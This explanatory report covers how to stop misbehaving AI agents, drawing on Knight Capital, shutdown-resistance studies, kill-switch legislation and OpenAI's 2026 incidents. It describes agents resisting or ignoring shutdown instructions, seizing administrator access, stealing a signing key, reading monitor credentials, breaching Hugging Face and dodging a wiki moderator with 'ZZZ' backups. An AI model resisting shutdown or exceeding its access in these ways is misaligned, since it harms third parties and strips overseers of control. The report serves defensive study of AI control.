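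Shutting off the model service may not stop work the agent has already started. Suppose the agent wrote a script that deletes duplicates every hour. The script doesn't need a model, so it will keep running even if every AI system in the company is off. Similarly, an opinion article in Gulf News says that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. The article warns that staff could see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still working through earlier instructions.

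Cutting the power to stop an AI system also takes down any logs and restore tools in the same building. Scheduled jobs may start again when the power returns, so the stop may be less complete than it looks.

Responders should usually choose the narrowest level of shutdown that is certain to stop the harm. If they don't know how many copies of the agent are running, they can't rely on ending processes one by one. They also need a list, made in advance for each agent, of the queues, schedules, subagents and software releases it can start, and a way to pause each one.

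### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm whose order-routing program handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the program made trades that cost the firm over $460 million. It was not an AI system, but it acted much faster than the staff could, and nobody had prepared a way to stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

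A technician had installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. That server kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's main problem was stopping the program, not detecting the error. Before the market opened at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of unwanted shares building up. But Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading.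 In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old function too.

If the staff had disconnected the program first, they could have looked for the fault afterwards and a wrong guess would have cost little.

An automatic limit would have been better still. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. After 45 minutes, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion more than it wanted of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned of others. Together, those positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the program passed the limit within the first second, before any person could have responded. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this program.

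The $6.65 billion of positions was still there after the orders stopped, and Knight made its loss on those positions.

Working stops seem to be rare in AI incidents too. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI harms. He kept 1,213 for analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where someone could in principle have stopped a physical or agentic system but nobody did, people usually lacked the technical means to stop it. The database contains only reported incidents, so the 80% figure does not describe AI systems in general.

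### Requirements for a working stop

A shutdown has to cover every instance, including ones the responders have forgotten. The security executive Brian Trzupek, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, advises companies to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload an identity whose access they can revoke. Revoking a group's access also cuts off any unlisted subagent that had to join the group to get access, whereas a command sent to a list of known machines would miss it.

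The stop must also not depend on anything the AI system can alter, including the machine that issues the command, the network that carries it and the accounts of the people who send it. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents gained administrator control of an internal package server at OpenAI. They could have interfered with any stop command that passed through that server. Engineers can check whether an agent's current access would let it change or disable any component in the command's path.

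How fast a shutdown must be depends on how quickly the agent acts and how much it can do in one step. A person may be fast enough to stop an agent that drafts reports, but a program like Knight's needs an automatic limit. The execution delay also includes the time responders spend finding the right screen and logging in, so they should measure it from the order to stop until the agent's last action that took effect.

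The system has to be safe once it has stopped. Perez gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. Software can have the same problem. If an agent is moving customer records and is stopped after deleting them from the old table but before writing them to the new one, the stop loses data. Engineers can avoid this by putting each move in a database transaction. Otherwise, the stop can let the current step finish and block the next one, with a time limit so that an endless step can't delay the shutdown indefinitely.

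Saving evidence should not delay the stop. When OpenAI found the compromised package server on 5 July, it took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders can follow a similar order on any machine by first cutting its access, then pausing it without deleting it, and then copying its memory and disks. A company that already sends its logs to separate storage has less to save at that point. Companies should check whether their cloud software deletes stopped machines, because some setups delete them and their files within minutes.

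An attacker who can trigger a shutdown can stop a company's agents at will, including any that defend its network. Perez reports a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. The system that carries out a shutdown should therefore verify who sent the command, and commands with wider effects need stronger checks. One on-call engineer might be able to pause a single agent, while stopping the whole model service might take two people. If the shutdown system can only stop things, an attacker also gains less from misusing it.

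Finally, someone has to test the shutdown regularly. In a useful test, engineers start a harmless agent, let it create a subagent, schedule a job and queue a payment to a test account, and then trigger the shutdown. They record what continues and for how long. Tests can also cause losses. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one of Knight Capital's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The test plan should therefore include a check that everything has returned to normal.

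### Permission that expires unless renewed

Stopping an agent with a halt command or by cancelling its credential relies on messages that can fail to arrive. If the network is down, or one server still accepts a credential that the others refuse, the agent keeps working.

Permission that expires makes stopping the default. The agent receives a credential that works for, say, five minutes, and a separate service renews it unless someone objects. To stop the agent, responders stop the renewals. They don't have to reach the agent or even know where it is running.

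The agent can still act until its last permission runs out:

> most calls after renewal stops = calls per second × (permission lifetime + clock error)

If the permission lasts five minutes, the clocks may differ by ten seconds and the agent makes two calls a second, the agent can make up to 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 calls after responders stop renewals. This worst case occurs if the service renewed the permission just before then and the clock that checks the expiry is ten seconds slow. On average, the last permission will be about half used, which leaves roughly 300 calls.

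With a lifetime of 30 seconds, the maximum falls to 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 calls. But for 1,200 agents, the renewal service must then issue 40 permissions a second instead of 4, and if it fails, every agent stops within about half a minute. A five-minute lifetime gives engineers more time to repair it. Companies can also limit the number of calls each permission allows. A fixed limit, such as 100 calls, would hold even if a clock were badly wrong.

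Even 80 calls may be too many. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the database, so expiry would not have helped. Expiry suits agents that do harm gradually, such as the retailer's. A destructive action that takes only one call still needs its own approval or delay.

Three details determine whether expiry works. The service that receives a call must check the expiry against its own clock, because an agent may be able to change the clock on its own machine. The agent must not be able to renew its own permission, which some login systems allow by issuing a second, longer-lived credential for that purpose. A system that queues work should check the permission again when it carries the work out. Otherwise, a payment the agent scheduled at 2:10 for the following morning will go through hours after the agent's permission has expired.

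In Tallam's design, authority passes down a chain of delegation, and when the planning agent's permission expires, its subagents lose the permissions they received through it. The design also fails closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control approves it, so a broken control blocks the agent.

It makes sense to use both cancellation and expiry. Responders cancel the credential, which normally takes effect in seconds, and expiry cuts off any server or copy the cancellation missed. Neither can stop an escaped copy that has its own weights and hardware, though both can shut it out of the company's systems.

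### Whether a model stops when told to

The simplest way to stop a model is to instruct it to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Palisade tested how well this works. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

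An explicit instruction from the user to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Perez reports that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should outrank anything the user types.

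Critics think the experiment measured confusion, because the models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setup and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they could comply by asking for the next problem. The resistance also vanished when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model that was trying to survive resist more.

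Thorstad adds that this was a single study of one harmless task, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining problem. He concludes that the study gives little support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

The critics are probably right about the cause, but an instruction still isn't a dependable way to stop an agent. They found the wording that worked by studying a known problem. Responders in an incident may get only one attempt, with an agent whose other instructions they haven't read.

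In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models and removed one source of ambiguity by letting the model check a digital signature to find out whether a request to stop came from its operator. They took recordings of agents doing software work, inserted the request at ten different points, and noted what each model did next. The request had six versions, from a plain "stop now" to a warning about the budget. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of standard test tasks, and in 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

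In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine. Some of these models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work. But the failure rate overstates resistance, because in about 18% of the failures in these sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The trials also recorded only the model's response to an inserted request, and nobody executed its commands on the two sets of test tasks.

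Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they planted false stop requests in files that the agents had to read. The table gives the results for one of the two sets of standard tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
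| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't check who had sent a shutdown request, most either ignored many genuine requests or obeyed many false ones. Fable 5 always complied when it could check the signature and ignored 23% of requests when it couldn't, which looks more like caution about unverified text than resistance to shutdown. Training a model to obey every stop request may therefore make it easier for an outsider to shut it down.

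Low failure rates still matter when there are many agents. About 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's July evaluation. If each had a 1.4% chance of ignoring a request to stop, about 17 would have kept working. In 77% of the failures in tests without a signature check, the model continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay. Responders who waited for a refusal would have missed most of the failures.

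Perez concludes from the earlier experiments that a shutdown must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. The newer results support this conclusion, even though the rates are much lower. Responders can still ask the agent to stop first, since an agent that complies may leave its work in a tidier state. But the gateway should cut off the agent's access a few seconds later, whether or not the agent has replied.

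### The cost of stopping by mistake

The easier a stop is to trigger, the more often it will interrupt legitimate work. If stopping costs C and an incident that runs on would cost L, stopping is worthwhile when the probability p of a real incident is high enough:

> p > C ÷ L

Suppose losing the customer database would cost the retailer £400,000 and closing the shop for an hour would cost £2,000. Closing the shop then makes sense if the chance of a real incident is above 0.5%. Pausing only the clean-up agent for an hour might cost £20, so it makes sense above 0.005%. If the monitoring software raises ten false alarms a week, pausing the agent each time costs £200 a week and closing the shop costs £20,000. A manager who sees the larger bill will probably order the engineers to switch off the automatic stop. These calculations assume that the stop works and that the company can estimate the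 loss from an incident, which is harder than estimating the cost of a stop.

Without a way to stop only part of a service, a company has to stop more of it than necessary. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Some of those users may have run important services that depended on the models. A hospital or bank that uses a hosted model needs a fallback in case its provider shuts the model off for any reason.

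Responders also have options short of a full shutdown. Tallam lists six ways to intervene: pause the agent, refer its action to a person, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll it back. The retailer could remove the agent's permission to delete, which would stop the harm while letting the agent continue to list duplicates for a person to check. However, responders need to know more about what is going wrong to use the milder measures, so these suit a suspicious pattern better than an incident in which records are already disappearing.

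### What the NCSC advises and OpenAI plans

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents after several incidents of unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately. The NCSC adds that halting an agent may take more than ending its process, and suggests controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and its model.

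It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A proxy, such as the gateway that logs tool calls, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. The agent then has no copy to pass to a subagent, which makes the credential easier to cut off. The decision delay is likely to be longest when an agent misbehaves at night, for example by starting to delete records at 2:00 a.m. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and move to nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective.

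The advice covers most of the requirements for a stop, but it leaves organisations to work out how fast "immediately" has to be. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI connected its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so uncertainty leads to a stop, the opposite of what happened at Knight.

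Together the two periods allow an hour before the pause, plus the time to carry it out. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, and in that case an hour would have been fast enough. An hour would be too slow for an agent that can do serious harm in minutes, as Knight's program did, so such agents also need automatic limits.

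Two other parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published its report in August. One is a set of company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of task, so that responders can stop a whole group without tracking down each run. The other is a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond "within a short period of time", which OpenAI has not specified. Ending an evaluation by mistake usually wastes some computing time and causes a delay, so the period can be much shorter than it would be for a service that customers depend on.

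## Who may order a shutdown, and whether they would

OpenAI's plan to pause an activity unless staff can show that an alert is false only works if the staff on duty have the authority to pause it. The retailer's on-call engineer could cut off the clean-up agent at 2:16 a.m., but if she needs a director's approval, she has to wait until the director answers the phone. Even with the authority, she may hesitate, because she will have to explain the lost sales if she closes the shop over a false alarm, whereas nobody will see a disaster she prevents.

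A company can settle much of this in a page of text. It should name who may stop each system, with a deputy for every hour of the week, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest false alarm. Restarting should need more approvals than stopping, because a mistaken pause leaves the retailer with an hour of clean-up work, while a mistaken restart lets the agent back into the database.

### Which copies each party can reach

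| Who | What they can stop | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| An operator, such as the retailer, that runs agents on someone else's model | Its own agents, their credentials and the jobs they started | Other companies' agents, and the weights |
| The model's developer | Every copy on hardware it controls, and any customer's access to those copies | Stolen or published weights, and scripts that agents left on customers' machines |
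| A cloud provider | Any machine it rents out, whatever is running there | Machines elsewhere |
| A government | Usually nothing directly, but it can order the others to act | Companies outside its jurisdiction, and copies nobody can find |

A cloud provider that unknowingly hosts an escaped copy of an AI system may see only a customer paying for accelerators, so someone has to tell the provider which machine to stop.

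Responsibility is less clear when a company buys software with an agent built in. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut the agent down. Both need a way to do so, because they can stop different things. The customer can revoke the agent's access to the customer's data within minutes, while the vendor can stop a fault that affects all its customers. Their contract should let either act without waiting for the other.

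### What the laws and bills require

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off a single account or all users, and shut the model down. It covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

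The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds could occur well before such harm, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

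The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and notify users where possible. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

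Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would only have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps than a shutdown, such as reducing a model's computing power, disabling single capabilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* overstates the bill by listing the first two among the things companies would have to be able to do.

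The bill might not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, but the intrusion began during an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. Read literally, the revenue condition could also exclude a model in its first year on sale. The secretary could correct the revenue condition when updating who is covered each year, but only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

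The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, supporters will have to start again with a new bill in January.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch on advanced models sold in the United States, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul's objection alone blocked the request, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. The objection blocked this faster route but did not defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

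A third approach, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government would not have to wait for an incident. Broadband Breakfast reports that in late November the bill's sponsors were still revising how it would affect state laws.

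Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems that their overseers can interrupt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring to a safe halt. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to an employee who isn't allowed to stop the system would therefore not satisfy the law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These requirements take effect on the same postponed dates as the logging duties.

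For general-purpose models, Article 93 instead lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Action under either article cannot retrieve a copy that someone has already downloaded.

California came close to a broader rule in 2024. Before training a very large model, developers would have needed under its bill SB 1047 to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy or derivative they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who trained or ran such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

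In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government rejected it. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking access to models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

### The case for a mandated switch

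According to Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that developers of the most advanced systems currently have no duty to keep a working way to intervene. A company racing its competitors has a reason to postpone work that brings in no revenue, but a law would require the same work of all the largest companies. The article also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which the law would presumably cover, as saying that the industry has an accelerator but no brakes.

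Many companies that use agents are unprepared too. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from alarming figures. The survey supports a different remedy from Lieu's bill, which is aimed at the companies that supply large models. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, addresses the problem more directly because it would have NIST write guidance on finding and controlling agents inside an organisation's own network.

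The strongest argument for a statute may be that the US government can already force a model off the market by cruder means. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. The reason was the models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to a statement on Lieu and Moran's bill in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A law with written triggers, milder first steps and a route to court might do less damage. However, the bill would leave the export-control powers in place, so the government could still use them instead.

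### Objections and replies

Many critics worry about how a shutdown would affect services that depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt companies' work overnight and cause economic harm if officials triggered it too readily. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Few makers of such software would be large enough for Lieu's bill to require one. But a hospital would still lose the software if the government shut down the model that the software ran on.

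The bill partly answers this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. An order could also start with a single account. The TechRadar article, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, recommends an even narrower response, revoking one agent's credentials while everything else keeps running. This is the right first step if responders know which credentials the agent holds. But the same article warns that few organisations know their own systems well enough to contain a problem quickly, so they need a broader stop in reserve.

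Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). Defenders can point to the proportionality requirement, the report the secretary must send to Congress, and the appeals court.

The wording gives Thierer's concern some force, though. Pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend can count as loss of control, however little harm it causes. If the retailer's agent ran on a covered model, its unauthorised deletions might qualify. With millions of agents at work, a secretary who wanted a pretext to act against a company could probably find one. The proportionality rule would limit the order, but the first appeal goes to the official who issued it. Congress could reduce the danger by adding a harm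 threshold or requiring a court to review each order within days. Kennedy's bill avoids the problem by leaving the switch with the company, but then nobody can overrule a company that refuses to use it.

Thierer also expects companies to build only what the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". That is a reason to require tests of the whole shutdown, including queued work and restarts, rather than a certificate that a switch exists. Lieu's bill would let officials inspect a company after an emergency order but would not require drills beforehand.

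A mandated switch could also give attackers a new target. Under Lieu's bill, the company carries out the order and the government gets no direct access, according to Anadolu Agency. This makes the objection less serious than it would be for a government-operated switch that reached every company's servers. An attacker could still forge an order or take over the company's own shutdown system. The company can guard against forgery by calling back a known official on a known number, which would delay the shutdown by a few minutes.

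The hardest objection to answer is that a shutdown order has no effect on copies abroad or on published weights. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many networks, and that responders would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Lieu doesn't claim that an order would reach that far. In an August interview on his website, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he argued that the bill is urgent because of unauthorised hacks by advanced closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights.

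The objection is much weaker for closed models, because the developer can stop every copy it hosts. For an open-weight model, a government can at most ask hosting companies to remove the copies they can find. The objection also applies more to Britain than to the United States, where the companies behind many of the most advanced closed models have their headquarters.

### What companies have done when stopping was costly

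When a developer weighs the cost of a shutdown against the loss from an incident, it may count only its own share of each. Suppose shutting down a model for a day would cost the developer $100 million and its customers $300 million. Letting the incident continue would cause $2 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $200 million.

| Whose costs count | Calculation | Chance of a real incident that justifies stopping |
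|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | (100 + 300) ÷ 2,000 | 20% |
| The developer's only | 100 ÷ 200 | 50% |
| The developer's, with a $20 million fine for defying an order | (100 − 20) ÷ 200 | 40% |

In this example, the largest daily fine in Lieu's bill closes only a third of the gap. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might matter more to the company than the fine. Officials, by contrast, may order a shutdown too early if the public would blame them for a disaster but not for the customers' losses.

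In August 2025, customers made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored access for paying users. The withdrawal was not a response to an emergency, so the reversal is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act in one. But it does suggest that users' attachment to a model can become an obstacle to withdrawing it, even when a newer one is available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when few people still chose it.

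The suspension of Fable 5 affected paying customers. It shows that a large developer can withdraw a popular model when a government orders it to restrict access, but not what Anthropic would have done without the order.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence of willingness, because no public order required them. Axios reported that the company announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

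A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

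These pauses delayed OpenAI's future products in a highly competitive market, so they were probably expensive. But the press understood them mainly as pauses in training, which customers don't depend on from hour to hour. They are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would switch off a model that hospitals and banks were using. They also followed incidents, when public attention had already given OpenAI more reason to stop.

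### Making a stop cheaper

An operator can reduce its own losses from a shutdown, though not the developer's. ITPro's interviewees advise companies to list the models, providers and data that each important process relies on, and then plan a fallback for each. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security warns that small companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

That shared dependence can leave companies without a working fallback. If thousands of them plan to switch to the same rival model, it may not have the capacity to serve them all at once. A model from another provider may run in the same cloud as the original, and an earlier version of the failed model may have the same fault. Each fallback should therefore differ from the original in whatever is most likely to fail.

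For a short stop, the best fallback may be to have people take over the work. The retailer was justified in closing the shop for an hour if the chance of a real incident was above 0.5%. Suppose staff can take orders by phone and on a simple form that doesn't touch the database, and this saves three-quarters of the sales. The cost of closing then falls from £2,000 to £500, and the threshold falls to 0.125%. The engineer can act on much weaker evidence, and she has less to explain if she was wrong.

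The saving is real only if the staff can do the agent's work. People forget procedures they never use, and a team that has handed most of its work to an agent may be too small to take it back. In a useful rehearsal, the retailer switches the agent off for an afternoon without telling the sales staff in advance. It records how many orders they complete, which ones they postpone, and how long it takes to enter the paper orders afterwards. If the backlog becomes unmanageable after six hours, the retailer knows how long it can leave the agent off and which orders staff should take first.

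## Removing every foothold and returning to a trusted state

The retailer will eventually want to switch the agent, or a replacement, back on. If the engineers have only stopped the agent, the trouble may start again within minutes. Before it was stopped, the agent may have created an account, copied the live database password into a file, or saved a note for its next session that logging in to the live system is the quickest way to find duplicates. Security engineers use the word "foothold" for anything left behind that lets an intruder return.

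| Foothold | How it brings the problem back | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| An account the agent created | The agent, or another one, logs in again | Deleting the account and closing its sessions |
| A copied key or password | It works from any machine, even after engineers rebuild the one it came from | Replacing the key, which makes every copy useless |
| Altered code | The change runs again at the next restart or release | Rebuilding from a clean source |
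| Saved notes | A new session reads them and follows the same plan | Deleting them everywhere agents can write |
| Training data that rewards the misbehaviour | The next model learns it | Removing the data and retiring models trained on it |

Containment, eradication and recovery need different evidence. The retailer's engineers can confirm containment by watching the deletions stop on their screens. Eradication is complete only when no foothold remains. Nobody can observe that directly, so the engineers have to infer it from records and searches. During recovery, they reconnect systems and restart agents, which makes any foothold they missed useful again.

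Cleaning up before containing the problem can be hopeless. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that agents turned the wiki into a bulletin board in May and June 2026. A moderator deleted the agents' pages one by one while they were still writing. The agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and created backups with names beginning "ZZZ". For several days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks. If the wiki had been able to block all editing first, the moderator would have had a fixed number of pages to delete.

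### OpenAI's first clean-up

In July 2026, OpenAI had to clean up after its own agents twice. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Many ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal package server. Since May, agents had also been using that server to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator rights on the server on 26 June. They created accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that let them run commands there.

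On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July.

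The outage led responders to the unauthorised account and the add-ons. By the early hours of 6 July, they had a rebuilt server running, had withdrawn the shared credential and had blocked the paths the agents had used. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so the repair seemed to work. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

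The responders had removed the footholds they knew about, but one was probably in the model's weights, which rebuilding a server does not change. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and it found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. On the new server, the agents soon invented another way to leave notes, using folder names.

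The agents also still had a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the unsolved tasks before restarting the test would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat, but it would also have made the test less useful for measuring the limits of a model's ability.

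OpenAI had the information it needed to be more cautious. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and unauthorised internet access around 26 May, and the on-call staff saw the board again on 27 June. But the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at the time of the board or its significance.

### The breach at Hugging Face and the key in the cache

On 10 July, an agent found 14 credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials belonged to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, agents looking for the solutions to their test ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours.

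On 13 July, agents also stole the signing key of OpenAI's rebuilt package server. The server uses this key to sign the tokens that identify users, so anyone with the key can forge an administrator's token. The agents left a copy of the key in the server's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read its contents without logging in.

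OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so the key still worked six days later. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test run found the files and made themselves administrators. They didn't need a surviving account or a hidden program. Replacing the key would have kept them out, but deleting every account the first agents had created or shutting down only the first model would not have.

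A monitoring alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a central store. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The limit of about an hour in OpenAI's later plan would have stopped the run before the agents read these secrets.

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage, and later removed the package server from that research environment.

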